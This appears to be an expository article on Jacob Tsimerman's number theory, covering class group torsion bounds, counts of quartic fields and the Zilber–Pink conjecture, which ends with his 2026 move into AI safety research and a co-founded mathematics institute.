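Bhargava, Shankar and colleagues (2017), in *Bounds on 2-torsion in class groups of number fields and integral points*, gave the first non-trivial bounds on 2-torsion for every degree above 2. Tsimerman was one of the six authors, with Manjul Bhargava, Arul Shankar, Takashi Taniguchi, Frank Thorne and Yongqiang Zhao. (Arul Shankar is not the Ananth Shankar who worked on André–Oort.) The paper appeared in the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* in 2020. Up to a constant, $h_2(K)$ is at most

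$$D^{0.2784\ldots+\varepsilon}\ \text{ for } n=3,4,\qquad D^{\frac12-\frac1{2n}+\varepsilon}\ \text{ for } n\geq5.$$

For $D=10^{12}$, ignoring constants and $\varepsilon$, the trivial bound is 1,000,000. The new bound is about 2,200 for cubic and quartic fields and about 63,000 for fields of degree 5.

The proof represents ideal classes by lattice points. If the class of an ideal $I$ has order 2, then $I^2$ consists of the multiples of a single number $\beta$. Minkowski's theorem on lattice points in convex bodies lets one choose $I$ within its class so that $\beta$ and all its conjugates have absolute value at most $D^{1/n}$. Since $\beta$ determines $I$, it is enough to count the possible $\beta$.

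With their conjugates as coordinates, the integers of $K$ form a lattice in $\mathbb{R}^n$ with cells of volume about $\sqrt D$. The allowed $\beta$ lie in a box of volume about $D$, so one expects about $\sqrt D$ of them. But if the cells were very long and thin, the box could contain many more lattice points than that.

Multiplication in $K$ prevents this. Suppose that $K$ is cubic, and choose a basis $1,v,w$ of its integers that is as short as possible, with $v$ no longer than $w$. Then $|v||w|$ is about $\sqrt D$. The number $v^2$ cannot be a combination of $1$ and $v$ alone, because $v$ would then have degree 2. So $v^2$ involves $w$, which means that $|w|$ is at most a constant times $|v|^2$. Hence

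$$|w|^3\;\leq\;C\,|v|^2|w|^2\;\leq\;C'D,$$

and $w$ is no longer than about $D^{1/3}$, the side of the box. A similar argument gives $D^{1/n}$ in degree $n$. This cannot be improved for fields such as $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt[3]{2})$, or more generally $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt[3]{p})$ with $p$ prime, where $D$ is usually $27p^2$ and the longest basis element is $p^{2/3}$.

So far the count is about $\sqrt D$, which is no real improvement on the trivial bound. The improvement comes from the norm of $\beta$, which is a square up to sign because it is the norm of $I^2$. The points of the box lie on about $D^{1/2-1/n}$ lines $\beta+m$, where $m$ runs over whole numbers up to about $D^{1/n}$. On each line the norm is a polynomial $f(m)$ of degree $n$, so the points to be counted give integer solutions of $y^2=\pm f(x)$ with $|y|$ at most about $\sqrt D$.

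Here Bombieri and Pila's theorem on integer points, the forerunner of the Pila–Wilkie theorem, applies. An irreducible curve of degree $n$ has at most $CN^{1/n+\varepsilon}$ integer points in a square of side $N$. With $N=\sqrt D$, each line contributes at most $D^{1/(2n)+\varepsilon}$ points, up to a constant, and multiplying by the number of lines gives the exponent $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2n}$. (If $f$ is the square of a polynomial, the curve is reducible, but this happens for few enough $\beta$ that they do not affect the bound.)

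### Integral points on elliptic curves

When $K$ is cubic, the curves $y^2=\pm f(x)$ are elliptic curves, and there are about $D^{1/6}$ of them. Harald Helfgott and Akshay Venkatesh had bounded the number of integral points (points with whole-number coordinates) on such curves in *Integral points on elliptic curves and 3-torsion in class groups*. Apart from finitely many torsion points, the rational points of an elliptic curve form a lattice in a Euclidean space whose dimension $r$ is the rank of the curve. One can sort the integral points into a small number of groups so that the angle between any two points in a group, measured at the origin, is at least nearly 60°. Sphere-packing bounds then limit each group to at most about $2^{0.4014r}$ points.

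Armand Brumer and Kenneth Kramer had shown that $2^r$ is at most about $h_2(K)$. Combining the two results gives

$$h_2(K)\leq C\,D^{1/6+\varepsilon}\,h_2(K)^{0.4014},$$

with the unknown quantity on both sides. If one starts from the trivial exponent $0.5$ on the right, the left side gets the exponent $0.367$. Putting that back in gives $0.314$, and the process converges to $0.2784$.

For quartic fields, Bhargava and colleagues use a lemma from Tsimerman's 2011 paper on Galois orbits. If a quartic polynomial has roots $a,b,c,d$, then $ab+cd$, $ac+bd$ and $ad+bc$ are the roots of its cubic resolvent. By the lemma, the class groups of the quartic field and of the resolvent's cubic field have 2-torsion of almost the same size, so the bound for cubic fields carries over to quartic fields.

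The same loop improves the bound for elliptic curves. A curve of discriminant $\Delta$ has at most $C|\Delta|^{0.1117\ldots+\varepsilon}$ integral points, where the earlier exponent was $0.2007$. For $|\Delta|=10^{12}$ this lowers the bound from about 256 to 22, again ignoring the constants. The constants matter for small examples. The curve $y^2=x^3+17$ has discriminant $-124848$, for which the formula without its constant gives less than 4, but the curve has 16 integral points, among them $(5234,378661)$.

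### What has improved since

In *On the 2-torsion in class groups of number fields*, Bonolis (2025) lowered the exponent slightly in every degree 5 and above. Bonolis lets one more coordinate vary and counts points on surfaces instead of curves. In degree 5, the exponent drops from $0.4$ to at most $0.3983$. In a version dated November 2026, Bonolis still calls the general conjecture "wide open".

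For other primes $\ell$, the larger advance came from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October 2026. It made a 2007 result of Jordan Ellenberg and Venkatesh unconditional, as Frei and colleagues showed. The method is easiest to see for an imaginary quadratic field of discriminant $-D$. Take two different prime ideals $\mathfrak p$ and $\mathfrak q$ above split primes $p$ and $q$, and suppose that their classes differ only by $\ell$-torsion. Then $(\mathfrak p\bar{\mathfrak q})^\ell$ consists of the multiples of some $\alpha=(a+b\sqrt{-D})/2$, and

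$$(pq)^\ell=\frac{a^2+b^2D}{4}.$$

If $(pq)^\ell<D/4$, then $b=0$ and $\alpha$ is an ordinary whole number. The ideal would then equal its own complex conjugate, which is impossible when $\mathfrak p\neq\mathfrak q$. So the split primes up to about $D^{1/(2\ell)}$ all give different elements of the class group modulo its $\ell$-torsion. Under the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, about half of the primes in this range split, which improves the trivial bound by a factor of nearly $D^{1/(2\ell)}$.

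In degree $n$ the exponent is

$$\frac12-\frac1{2\ell(n-1)}.$$

For the 5-torsion of a quadratic field with $D=10^{12}$, this gives a bound of about 63,000 instead of 1,000,000. Nobody had previously improved the bound unconditionally by a power of $D$ for all quadratic fields when $\ell\geq5$. The stronger Riemann hypotheses proved in November do not improve this exponent, since Ellenberg and Venkatesh had already obtained it from GRH. For 2-torsion in fields of degree 3 or more, the 2020 bound is still better.

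*A new pointwise bound for 3-torsion of class groups* (Chan and Koymans, 2025) also improved the bound for quadratic fields, lowering the exponent from $1/3$ to about $0.3193$, partly by reusing Helfgott and Venkatesh's sphere packing. Arul Shankar and Tsimerman had already reached $1/4$ by assuming standard conjectures about $L$-functions. They also applied these conjectures to 2-, 4- and 5-torsion in *Non-trivial bounds on 2, 3, 4, and 5-torsion in class groups* (2021).

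### Bhargava's count of quartic fields

How many number fields of degree $n$ have discriminant at most $X$ in absolute value? The expected answer is a constant times $X$, but by 2025 mathematicians had proved this only for degrees 2 to 5. Bhargava proved the main results in degrees 4 and 5. For a typical quartic field, the Galois symmetries permute the four roots of its defining polynomial in all 24 ways, and one calls it an $S_4$-field. Bhargava's theorem is that the number of these is asymptotic to

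$$\frac{5}{24}\prod_p\left(1+\frac1{p^2}-\frac1{p^3}-\frac1{p^4}\right)X\;\approx\;0.2535\,X,$$

where the product is over all primes.

The proof represents quartic fields by pairs of conics with integer coefficients. Two conics meet in four points, and the coordinates of one of these points generate the field. For example, the conics $y=x^2$ and $y^2=x+1$ meet where $x^4=x+1$, which gives an $S_4$-field of discriminant $-283$. Each conic has six coefficients, so each pair corresponds to an integer point in 12-dimensional space. The proof counts these points in a region, treating pairs that differ by a change of coordinates as the same.

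Most of the region is wide enough that its volume gives the number of integer points, but the region also has long, narrow cusps. Far out in a cusp, the coefficient of $x^2$ in both conics is an integer less than 1 in absolute value, so it is zero. Both conics then pass through the same rational point, so their four intersection points do not generate a quartic field. Bhargava could discard this part and estimate the rest by volume.

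### The secondary term

In degree 3, the main term alone is inaccurate. It predicts about 69,300 cubic fields with positive discriminant up to $X = 10^6$, but there are 54,600. David Roberts conjectured a second term proportional to $X^{5/6}$, which here is about $-14,800$ and brings the prediction close to the true number. Bhargava, Shankar and Tsimerman proved the conjecture, as did Taniguchi and Thorne independently.

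For quartic fields, the best error term after Bhargava's theorem was about $X^{23/24}$, which is larger than any term of size $X^{5/6}$. Shankar and Tsimerman (2025), in *Secondary terms in the counting functions of quartic fields*, found the second term when conditions at a few primes force every field in the count to be an $S_4$-field. They removed that restriction in August with Shankar and Tsimerman (2025), *Secondary terms in the counting functions of quartic fields II*. Their count is smoothed: each field has a weight that depends smoothly on $D/X$ and falls to zero, instead of counting fully up to $D=X$ and not at all afterwards. The smoothed number of $S_4$-fields is

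$$c_1X+c_2X^{5/6}+O\bigl(X^{13/16+\varepsilon}\bigr),$$

with explicit constants that depend on the weight. The margin over the error is narrow, since $X^{5/6}$ is larger than $X^{13/16}$ by a factor of only $X^{1/48}$. That factor reaches 10 when $X=10^{48}$.

The 2-torsion bound helps extend the result to all quartic fields. Quartic fields whose Galois group consists of the 12 even permutations correspond to 2-torsion classes of cyclic cubic fields. The previous bound on the number of these quartic fields was $X^{5/6+\varepsilon}$, as large as the secondary term. The 2020 bound lowered this to $X^{0.7784\ldots+\varepsilon}$, which is small enough to be absorbed into the error term.

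Much of the difficulty lies in the cusps, where some coefficients take only a few values and volume is a poor estimate of the count. Takuro Shintani's older method, based on Fourier analysis, is precise enough but counts every pair of conics, including those that give no quartic field. Bhargava's method can leave these out, but it loses the smaller terms. Shankar and Tsimerman use volume only for the coefficients with a large range and use zeta functions to sum exactly over the rest.

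In the second paper, Shankar and Tsimerman also have to deal with the far cusp, which now contains most of the unwanted pairs. They count these separately, by listing the algebras these pairs come from. This leaves two contributions of size $X^{5/6}$ that they could not evaluate, but they prove that the two cancel exactly.

According to Quanta Magazine, Tsimerman had long wanted to finish the project but had been avoiding its dense technical details. About two years before the award, he let himself make the Fields Medal an explicit goal, dropped his "fun side projects" and chose work he thought a prize committee would value. With that goal in mind, he and Shankar spent several months working through the calculations.

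No one has yet proved an unsmoothed count with a secondary term. Shankar and Tsimerman explain the obstacle with a simpler problem in the same 12 dimensions, replacing the discriminant with $Q^6$, where $Q$ is a positive definite quadratic form with whole-number coefficients. About $m^5$ integer points satisfy $Q=m$, so the count jumps by about $m^5=X^{5/6}$ when $X$ passes $m^6$. Any smooth formula for this count must therefore have an error of at least order $X^{5/6}$. The error may well be smaller for the discriminant, but a proof would have to use a property that $Q^6$ lacks.

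They also announced work on a secondary term for the 2-torsion of cubic fields. Bhargava had used the count of quartic fields to show that $h_2(K)$ averages $5/4$ over cubic fields with positive discriminant and $3/2$ over those with negative discriminant. For an individual cubic field, the best proven bound on $h_2(K)$ still has exponent $0.2784$.

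## The Zilber–Pink conjecture, the largest problem left open

The Manin–Mumford and André–Oort conjectures concern special points. The Zilber–Pink conjecture extends both to special subvarieties of every dimension, and it is still open in general. Tsimerman remarked in May 2026 that a general proof would end his main area of research. Since then OpenAI has proved the conjecture for abelian varieties, and Papas (2026), in *The Zilber-Pink conjecture for curves in $Y(1)^3$*, has proved it for curves in $\mathcal{A}_1\times\mathcal{A}_1\times\mathcal{A}_1$. ($Y(1)$ is another name for $\mathcal{A}_1$.)

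### Unlikely intersections

In three-dimensional space, a curve and a surface usually meet in points, and two curves usually don't meet. In general, one expects subvarieties of dimensions $a$ and $b$ in a space of dimension $n$ to meet only if $a+b\geq n$. Mathematicians call an intersection unlikely if $a+b<n$. A single unlikely intersection may be a coincidence, but an abelian variety or a Shimura variety can contain infinitely many special subvarieties, and a curve might have unlikely intersections with infinitely many of them.

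Multiplicative relations give the simplest examples. Take the curve of points $(x,y,z)=(t,1-t,1+t)$ with non-zero coordinates. A relation $x^ay^bz^c=1$, with integer exponents that are not all 0, defines a surface. Infinitely many points of the curve satisfy such a relation, because some power of $x$ is 1 whenever $t$ is a root of unity. Two independent relations define another curve, and two curves in space usually do not meet, but a few points of the original curve do satisfy two. For the golden ratio $\varphi=(1+\sqrt5)/2$, the point is $(\varphi,-1/\varphi,\varphi^2)$, which satisfies $z=x^2$ and $x^2y^2=1$. At $t=i$ the relations are $x^4=1$ and $y^4=z^4$.

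Bombieri, Masser and Zannier proved in 1999 that only finitely many points of this curve satisfy two independent relations. Their theorem covers every curve over a number field on which no product $x^ay^bz^c$ is constant, except when $a=b=c=0$. They first showed that the points satisfying at least one relation have bounded height. A second relation then bounds the number of conjugates of such a point, and by a theorem of Douglas Northcott only finitely many points have both bounded height and a bounded number of conjugates.

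Let $S$ be an abelian variety or a Shimura variety, and let $V$ be an irreducible subvariety of $S$ of dimension $d$ that lies in no proper special subvariety. The Zilber–Pink conjecture is that the points of $V$ on special subvarieties of codimension at least $d+1$ are not Zariski-dense in $V$. In an abelian variety, the special subvarieties are the translates of abelian subvarieties by torsion points. If $V$ is a curve, the conjecture implies that only finitely many points of $V$ lie on special subvarieties of codimension at least 2. Boris Zilber arrived at similar statements in 2002 while working on Schanuel's conjecture, and Richard Pink formulated the conjecture for mixed Shimura varieties in 2005.

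Zilber–Pink implies André–Oort. Suppose that the special points in $V$ are Zariski-dense, and let $T$ be the smallest special subvariety containing $V$. If $V\neq T$, then $T$ has dimension at least $d+1$. A special point is a special subvariety of dimension 0, so its codimension in $T$ is at least $d+1$. Zilber–Pink, applied to $V$ inside $T$, then implies that the special points are not dense in $V$, a contradiction. So $V=T$, and $V$ is special. The same argument with torsion points gives Manin–Mumford.

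Even the Mordell conjecture, that a curve $C$ of genus $g\geq2$ has only finitely many rational points, is a consequence. Place $C$ in its Jacobian $J$, and suppose for simplicity that $J$ is simple and has no self-maps except multiplication by whole numbers. The rational points of $J$ form a finitely generated group, so there are independent points $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_r$ such that every rational point $P$ of $C$ satisfies

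$$mP=n_1\gamma_1+\cdots+n_r\gamma_r$$

for some whole numbers with $m\geq1$. This equation defines a subgroup of codimension $g$ in $J^{r+1}$. The curve $C\times\{(\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_r)\}$ lies in no proper algebraic subgroup, because the $\gamma_i$ are independent. By Zilber–Pink, it therefore has only finitely many points on such subgroups, and there are only finitely many possible $P$.

### Abelian varieties

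The only proper algebraic subgroups of a simple abelian variety are finite, so for a curve in it the conjecture reduces to Manin–Mumford. The conjecture goes further for a product such as $E^3$, where $E$ is an elliptic curve without CM. There it concerns the points $(P,Q,R)$ of a curve that satisfy two independent relations $aP+bQ+cR=0$.

Philipp Habegger and Pila proved the conjecture for all curves in abelian varieties over number fields in 2016, and Fabrizio Barroero and Gabriel Dill extended this to the complex numbers. For subvarieties $V$ of higher dimension, Habegger had proved a height bound like that of Bombieri, Masser and Zannier. The bound applies only after removing from $V$ every positive-dimensional piece that lies in a translate of an abelian subvariety and is larger than the dimension count predicts.

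For some varieties, Habegger's bound applies to no points. Let $C$ be a curve of genus 3 with Jacobian $J$, and let $V$ be the surface $C\times C$ in the six-dimensional $J\times J$. Since $2+3<6$, one expects $V$ to miss the translate $J\times\{p\}$, but for each $p$ in $C$ they meet in the whole curve $C\times\{p\}$. These curves cover $V$, so removing them leaves no points to which the bound could apply.

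*The Abelian Zilber–Pink Conjecture* (OpenAI, 24 September 2026) proved the conjecture for all subvarieties of abelian varieties over the algebraic numbers. Barroero and Dill's work extends this to the complex numbers, as Dogra and Saha note in *Arithmetic jet spaces and the unramified Zilber-Pink conjecture* (2026). The theorem does not cover products of copies of $\mathbb{C}^\times$, for which Pila still gives Habegger's result as the most general.

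Surfaces like $C\times C$ arise in the study of which number fields the points of a curve can generate, a question Viray and Vogt (2026) ask in *Likely and unlikely ramification of algebraic points on curves*. Let $C$ be a curve over $\mathbb{Q}$ of genus at least 2 that has a rational divisor of degree 1 but no rational points, and suppose its Jacobian $J$ has only finitely many rational points. Take a point of $C$ whose coordinates generate a field of degree $\ell$, where $\ell$ is a prime that does not divide the number of rational points of $J$. The point's $\ell$ conjugates together form a divisor equivalent to $\ell D$, where $D$ is one of finitely many rational divisors of degree 1.

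If a prime $p$ ramifies totally in this field, all the conjugates reduce to a single point $P$ modulo $p$, so

$$\ell(P-D)=0.$$

If this happened for infinitely many $p$, there would also be such a point $P$ on $C$ in characteristic 0. But by Manin–Mumford, only finitely many points $P$ of $C$ make $P-D$ torsion, and $P-D$ is never zero because $C$ has no rational point. So no such $P$ exists when $\ell$ is large, and only finitely many primes ramify totally in the fields of degree-$\ell$ points. In a cyclic field of prime degree, every prime that ramifies does so totally. Viray and Vogt deduce that, for large $\ell$, $C$ has only finitely many points that generate cyclic fields of degree $\ell$.

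The exceptional primes can be large. For the genus-2 curve labelled 9977.a.9977.1 in the LMFDB, a database of number-theoretic objects, 2027 is the only odd prime of good reduction that ramifies totally in the field of a cubic point. For points of degree 5, the only such prime is 2837.

Suppose that the conjugates reduce to two points $P$ and $Q$, with multiplicities $a$ and $b$. The equation becomes $a(P-D)+b(Q-D)=0$, which defines a subgroup of codimension $g$ in $J\times J$. The point $(P-D,Q-D)$ lies on a translate of $C\times C$, so for $g\geq3$ the intersection is unlikely. Viray and Vogt had to assume a case of Zilber–Pink here. In October they wrote that, to their knowledge, this case was still open even for $g=3$, but it follows from OpenAI's theorem.

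Dogra and Saha's own method uses $p$-adic logarithms. Suppose every self-map of the abelian variety is defined over the base field. If a point lies on a subgroup, up to torsion, then so do all its conjugates, and their logarithms lie in one small linear space. For points over a fixed finite extension of the $p$-adic numbers, the logarithm is analytic on each of finitely many discs, and an Ax–Schanuel theorem shows that such points are not Zariski-dense. There are infinitely many discs over unramified extensions of unlimited degree, so Dogra and Saha combine the logarithms of $z,\sigma(z),\sigma^2(z),\dots$, where $\sigma$ is a lift of the Frobenius map, into functions that are analytic on all the discs at once.

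Their result on Zilber–Pink requires codimension at least $2d+1$, rather than $d+1$, and a bound on ramification at one prime, so OpenAI's theorem is stronger over number fields. But the $p$-adic theorem behind their result covers all points whose logarithms span a small enough space. Some of these points may lie on no proper algebraic subgroup, and the Zilber–Pink conjecture does not cover such points.

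For curves, related ideas give explicit bounds. In *A Buium-Coleman bound for the Zilber-Pink conjecture for curves inside abelian varieties*, Dogra and Pandit (2026) study the points of a curve that lie on subgroups of codimension at least 2. For a genus 3 curve in its Jacobian, with good reduction at 7, they show that the points of this kind that are ramified at 7 reduce to at most 78,436 different points modulo 7. They also bound the total number of the curve's points on such subgroups when no simple factor of the abelian variety occurs too often.

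### Three isogenous elliptic curves

Each condition defining a special subvariety of $\mathcal{A}_1^3$ either fixes a coordinate at a CM value or requires a cyclic isogeny of a given degree between two of the elliptic curves.

Consider the curve of triples $(E_t,E_{-t},E_{t^2})$ from the Legendre family. For most $t$, no two of the three elliptic curves are isogenous, but for infinitely many $t$, two of them are. At $t=\varphi$, the golden ratio again, all three are isomorphic, with $j$-invariant 2048, so two isogeny relations hold at once. This is an unlikely intersection. These elliptic curves do not have CM, so the point $(2048,2048,2048)$ is not special and André–Oort does not apply to it.

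Habegger and Pila proved in 2012 that if a curve over the algebraic numbers lies in no proper special subvariety, it has only finitely many points where two conditions hold, at least one of which involves CM. In 2017, Pila settled the case of curves not defined over the algebraic numbers. The remaining problem in $\mathcal{A}_1^3$ was to bound the number of points where three elliptic curves without CM are all isogenous.

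### Where point counting stalls

At such a point, let $\tau$ represent the first elliptic curve. Then $g\tau$ and $h\tau$ represent the other two, for some integer matrices $g$ and $h$ whose determinants are the degrees of the isogenies. One now counts pairs of matrices instead of special points. For some real pairs $(g,h)$, the curve of triples $(\tau,g\tau,h\tau)$ meets the preimage of $C$ in a fundamental domain, and these pairs form a definable set. Each Galois conjugate of the original point satisfies isogeny relations of the same degrees, so it gives another integer pair. If there are enough conjugates, the Pila–Wilkie theorem gives an algebraic arc of pairs $(g,h)$.

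As the pair moves along this arc, the curves $(\tau,g\tau,h\tau)$ typically sweep out an algebraic surface $W$ in $\mathbb{H}^3$ that contains a piece of the preimage of $C$. Then $W\times C$ has dimension 3 and meets the graph of the quotient map in dimension 1. Ax–Schanuel would require $W\times C$ to have dimension at least $1+3=4$, unless $C$ lies in a proper weakly special subvariety. Ax–Lindemann does not suffice here, because the preimage of $C$ does not contain all of $W$.

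The transcendence theorem is available, but no general lower bound is known for the number of conjugates $d$, which must be at least a fixed power of the degrees of the isogenies. Tsimerman obtained such bounds for special points from the theory of complex multiplication, which does not apply here. Masser and Wüstholz's theorem still applies and gives an isogeny of degree at most $C\max(h,d)^c$, where $h$ is the logarithmic height of the point, so it would suffice to bound $h$ by a power of $d$.

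In abelian varieties and products of $\mathbb{C}^\times$, the height bounds of Habegger and of Bombieri, Masser and Zannier do not depend on $d$. Pila points out that no bound independent of $d$ can hold on Shimura varieties, because it fails even for special points. CM $j$-invariants have unbounded logarithmic height, whereas every root of unity has height 0. For example, the $j$-invariant $-640320^3$ has logarithmic height about 40.

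Habegger and Pila bounded $h$ when the three coordinates of $C$ do not all have the same degree. For $(E_t,E_{-t},E_{t^2})$, the $j$-invariants are quotients of polynomials in $t$, of degrees 6, 6 and 12. If $t$ has logarithmic height $h$, these $j$-invariants have logarithmic heights of about $6h$, $6h$ and $12h$. The Faltings height of an elliptic curve is roughly one twelfth of the logarithmic height of its $j$-invariant, so the Faltings heights of $E_t$ and $E_{t^2}$ differ by about $h/2$. But an isogeny of degree $N$ changes the Faltings height by at most $\tfrac12\log N$. So if the two curves are isogenous, $h$ is at most about $\log N$, and Masser and Wüstholz's theorem then bounds $N$ by a power of $d$.

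On the line of points $(x,x+1,x+2)$, all three coordinates have degree 1. The three heights are nearly equal, and comparing them gives no bound.

### Bounding heights with G-functions

The height bounds for such curves come from G-functions. A G-function is a power series with algebraic coefficients that satisfies a linear differential equation. Its coefficients and their common denominators must also grow at most exponentially. The series $F(t)$ for the periods of the Legendre family is an example. Its coefficient of $t^n$ is $\binom{2n}{n}^2/16^n$, so multiplying by $16^n$ clears the denominator. The exponential series is not a G-function, because its denominators $n!$ grow too fast.

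Bombieri and Yves André developed the method in the 1980s. It relies on the fact that a number of large height is close to 0 at some place. For instance, 1000 is far from 0 as a real number, but its 2-adic and 5-adic absolute values are $1/8$ and $1/125$. The product of their reciprocals, $8\cdot125=1000$, is its height. On a curve $C$, one chooses a centre $s_0$ and a function $x$ that vanishes there. If a point $s$ has large height, then $\xi=x(s)$ is close to 0 at some places.

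Near $s_0$, G-functions in $x$ describe how the periods vary. Suppose their values at $\xi$ satisfy a polynomial relation at every place where $s$ is close to $s_0$, but the functions themselves do not satisfy it. One can build a combination of the G-functions that vanishes to very high order at 0, so its value at $\xi$ is tiny at all these places. But the product formula prevents a non-zero algebraic number from being too small at too many places. This gives an upper bound on the height of $\xi$, a result known as the André–Bombieri Hasse principle.

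An isogeny gives polynomial relations between complex periods. The hard part is to find relations that also hold at the $p$-adic places. Daw and Orr, who first applied the method to unlikely intersections, proved Zilber–Pink for every curve in $\mathcal{A}_1^3$ whose closure contains $(\infty,\infty,\infty)$, such as the line above. They take this point, where all three elliptic curves degenerate, as the centre. Near it, each elliptic curve is a $p$-adic quotient $\mathbb{C}_p^\times/q^{\mathbb{Z}}$, and these descriptions give relations that hold at all finite places simultaneously.

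In 2024 Papas extended this to curves that approach a boundary point whose coordinates are each $\infty$ or a CM $j$-invariant. In 2025 Daw, Orr and Papas added curves whose closure meets a "strongly special" curve in the boundary, such as a curve of points $(\infty,y,z)$ where an isogeny of fixed degree links the elliptic curves with $j$-invariants $y$ and $z$.

These results still leave out the curve of points

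$$\left(x,\ \frac{x}{x-1},\ \frac{2x}{x-3}\right).$$

Its coordinates all have degree 1, and it approaches the boundary at $(\infty,1,2)$, $(1,\infty,-1)$ and $(3,\tfrac32,\infty)$. None of the finite coordinates is a CM $j$-invariant, and at each point the two finite coordinates are the $j$-invariants of non-isogenous elliptic curves.

### Papas's proof for all curves in $\mathcal{A}_1^3$

The November 2026 theorem covers this curve and all others in $\mathcal{A}_1^3$ that lie in no proper special subvariety. The centre $s_0$ is now a point of the curve at which the three elliptic curves are isogenous and do not have CM. Let $s$ be another such point. At a prime of good reduction where $s$ is close to $s_0$, the elliptic curves at the two points have the same reductions. Composing the isogeny at $s$ from the first elliptic curve to the second with the isogeny at $s_0$ back to the first gives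 an endomorphism $\alpha$ of the reduction of the first elliptic curve. The third elliptic curve gives another endomorphism $\beta$. The traces of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are integers that one can express through the G-functions, but they may change from prime to prime.

If the reduced curve is ordinary, its endomorphisms commute, and $\alpha\beta=\beta\alpha$ is one relation that holds at all such primes. If it is supersingular, its endomorphisms span a four-dimensional quaternion algebra, which is not commutative. This is why Daw, Orr and Papas could previously bound the height only of points with few such supersingular primes.

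Papas removes the obstacle with a more flexible form of the Hasse principle, taken from OpenAI's *Quaternionic division points on curves in the Siegel threefold*, which concerns unlikely intersections in $\mathcal{A}_2$. This form lets one sort the places into classes and use different equations for each. If $s$ has degree $d$, it is enough that one class accounts for at least $c/d$ of the total closeness of $s$ to $s_0$, where $c > 0$ is a fixed constant. Papas needs only about $d$ classes, so one of them must account for that much.

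Papas sorts the archimedean places and those above finitely many exceptional primes by the values of the two traces, then handles the places where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ commute and those where one of the traces is zero. The remaining places are all supersingular. At these, Papas compares $s$ with a conjugate $s'$ whose reduction is the Frobenius twist of the reduction of $s$. The corresponding traces at $s$ and $s'$ are equal, which gives equations that do not involve the traces' unknown values.

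One must still show that these last equations are not trivial. If they were, there would be isogenies of bounded degree from the three elliptic curves at $s$ to the corresponding ones at $s'$. Let $m$ be the degree of the first isogeny. Combining its inverse with the Frobenius map gives an element $\theta$ of the quaternion algebra, of degree $p/m$, and Papas shows that

$$\theta\alpha\theta^{-1}=\pm\alpha,\qquad \theta\beta\theta^{-1}=\pm\beta.$$

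If one of the signs is negative, the trace of that endomorphism equals its own negative, so it is zero. If both signs are positive, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ commute with $\theta$. Since $p$ does not divide $m$, the degree $p/m$ is not a square, so $\theta$ is not a rational number. The elements that commute with $\theta$ therefore form a quadratic field, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ commute with each other. In either case the place would already belong to an earlier class, which is a contradiction.

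The height of $s$ is therefore at most a constant times a power of $d$. Masser and Wüstholz's theorem turns this into a lower bound on the number of conjugates, and Habegger and Pila's counting argument finishes the proof.

While writing notes on OpenAI's paper, Papas noticed that a proof was within reach. Two of the key steps, the comparison of $s$ with $s'$ and the argument with $\theta$, date from May 2026. On 18 November Papas described the strategy to ChatGPT and asked it to check that the lemmas in the notes were sufficient. The manuscript is still preliminary. Papas had prepared it for release, on the advice of senior colleagues, in case a proof of the same result appeared online.

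### The cases still open

For $n\geq4$, the theorem also covers points on a curve in $\mathcal{A}_1^n$ where two isogeny relations share a coordinate. It does not cover points where the first elliptic curve is isogenous to the second and the third to the fourth. In that case $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act on different elliptic curves, so it makes no sense to ask whether they commute.

A general proof would also have to cover subvarieties of dimension 2 or more and Shimura varieties such as $\mathcal{A}_g$. For the exceptional Shimura varieties, no isogeny theorem is available to deduce large Galois orbits from a height bound.

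Pink's conjecture also applies to families of abelian varieties. Masser and Zannier proved, for example, that the points with $x=2$ and $x=3$ on the Legendre curve $E_t$ are both torsion for only finitely many $t$. Gao and Habegger later proved a general relative version of Manin–Mumford. *Degeneracy loci and unlikely intersections in abelian schemes* (2026) adds cases for higher-dimensional subvarieties under a non-degeneracy condition, but describes the conjecture for families as open in general.

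Klingler has proposed a broader conjecture for variations of Hodge structure, in which the special subvarieties are the components of the Hodge locus. According to Pila, the results so far are mainly geometric and rely heavily on Ax–Schanuel theorems. These theorems control intersections of positive dimension, but isolated points require arithmetic. Nobody has yet proved that isolated points of the Hodge locus have algebraic coordinates, which is necessary for counting their Galois conjugates.

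## The move to OpenAI and AI safety research

By the time Papas's proof appeared in November 2026, Tsimerman had already turned to AI safety. He announced the change on 23 July, at the press conference after the medal ceremony. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that when someone asked the four winners what they would do next, Tsimerman replied, "I'll be starting a position at OpenAI."

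### The leave and the institute

Reports differ on whether Tsimerman was leaving his job at the University of Toronto or taking leave, but leave is much more likely. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026) says he was leaving the university, and mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026), a podcast notice from late August, also says he was leaving his professorship. Cohen, however, describes a leave, as does Hemmadi's *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (2026). The notes to his first podcast interview after the award, with TOE (2026), say he was leaving academia "temporarily". On 10 September, Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* still called him a professor at Toronto.

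He probably joined OpenAI in August, though his exact start date and duties are unclear. A Globes headline of 8 August said he had recently joined (*כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI*, 2026), and in September Hemmadi wrote that he "took a leave" to work on safety there.

In the second week of September, Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which he co-founded and serves as scientific director. It will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the people who build the most advanced AI models. The first full research semester begins in January 2027. Hemmadi reports initial funding of US$10 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

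The institute will hold seminars and run working groups, like a mathematics department. When peer review would take too long, it will publish lecture notes or blog posts instead. Tsimerman told Be Giant that MAISI has no interest in credit and "would be thrilled to be scooped". This is quite a change for Tsimerman, who has said that what he loves most in mathematics is being the first to solve a hard problem.

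It is unclear whether Tsimerman works at OpenAI and the institute at the same time or whether the institute job has replaced the one at OpenAI. Hemmadi mentions both jobs, and Be Giant describes the institute as unaffiliated with any larger institution or company, but neither says which is the case.

### Five ways AI could kill everyone

Tsimerman was worried about AI before he won the medal. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans. Tsimerman and Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, wrote it for people who hear warnings of human extinction and ask "But how?" They hope that public answers will build support for prevention.

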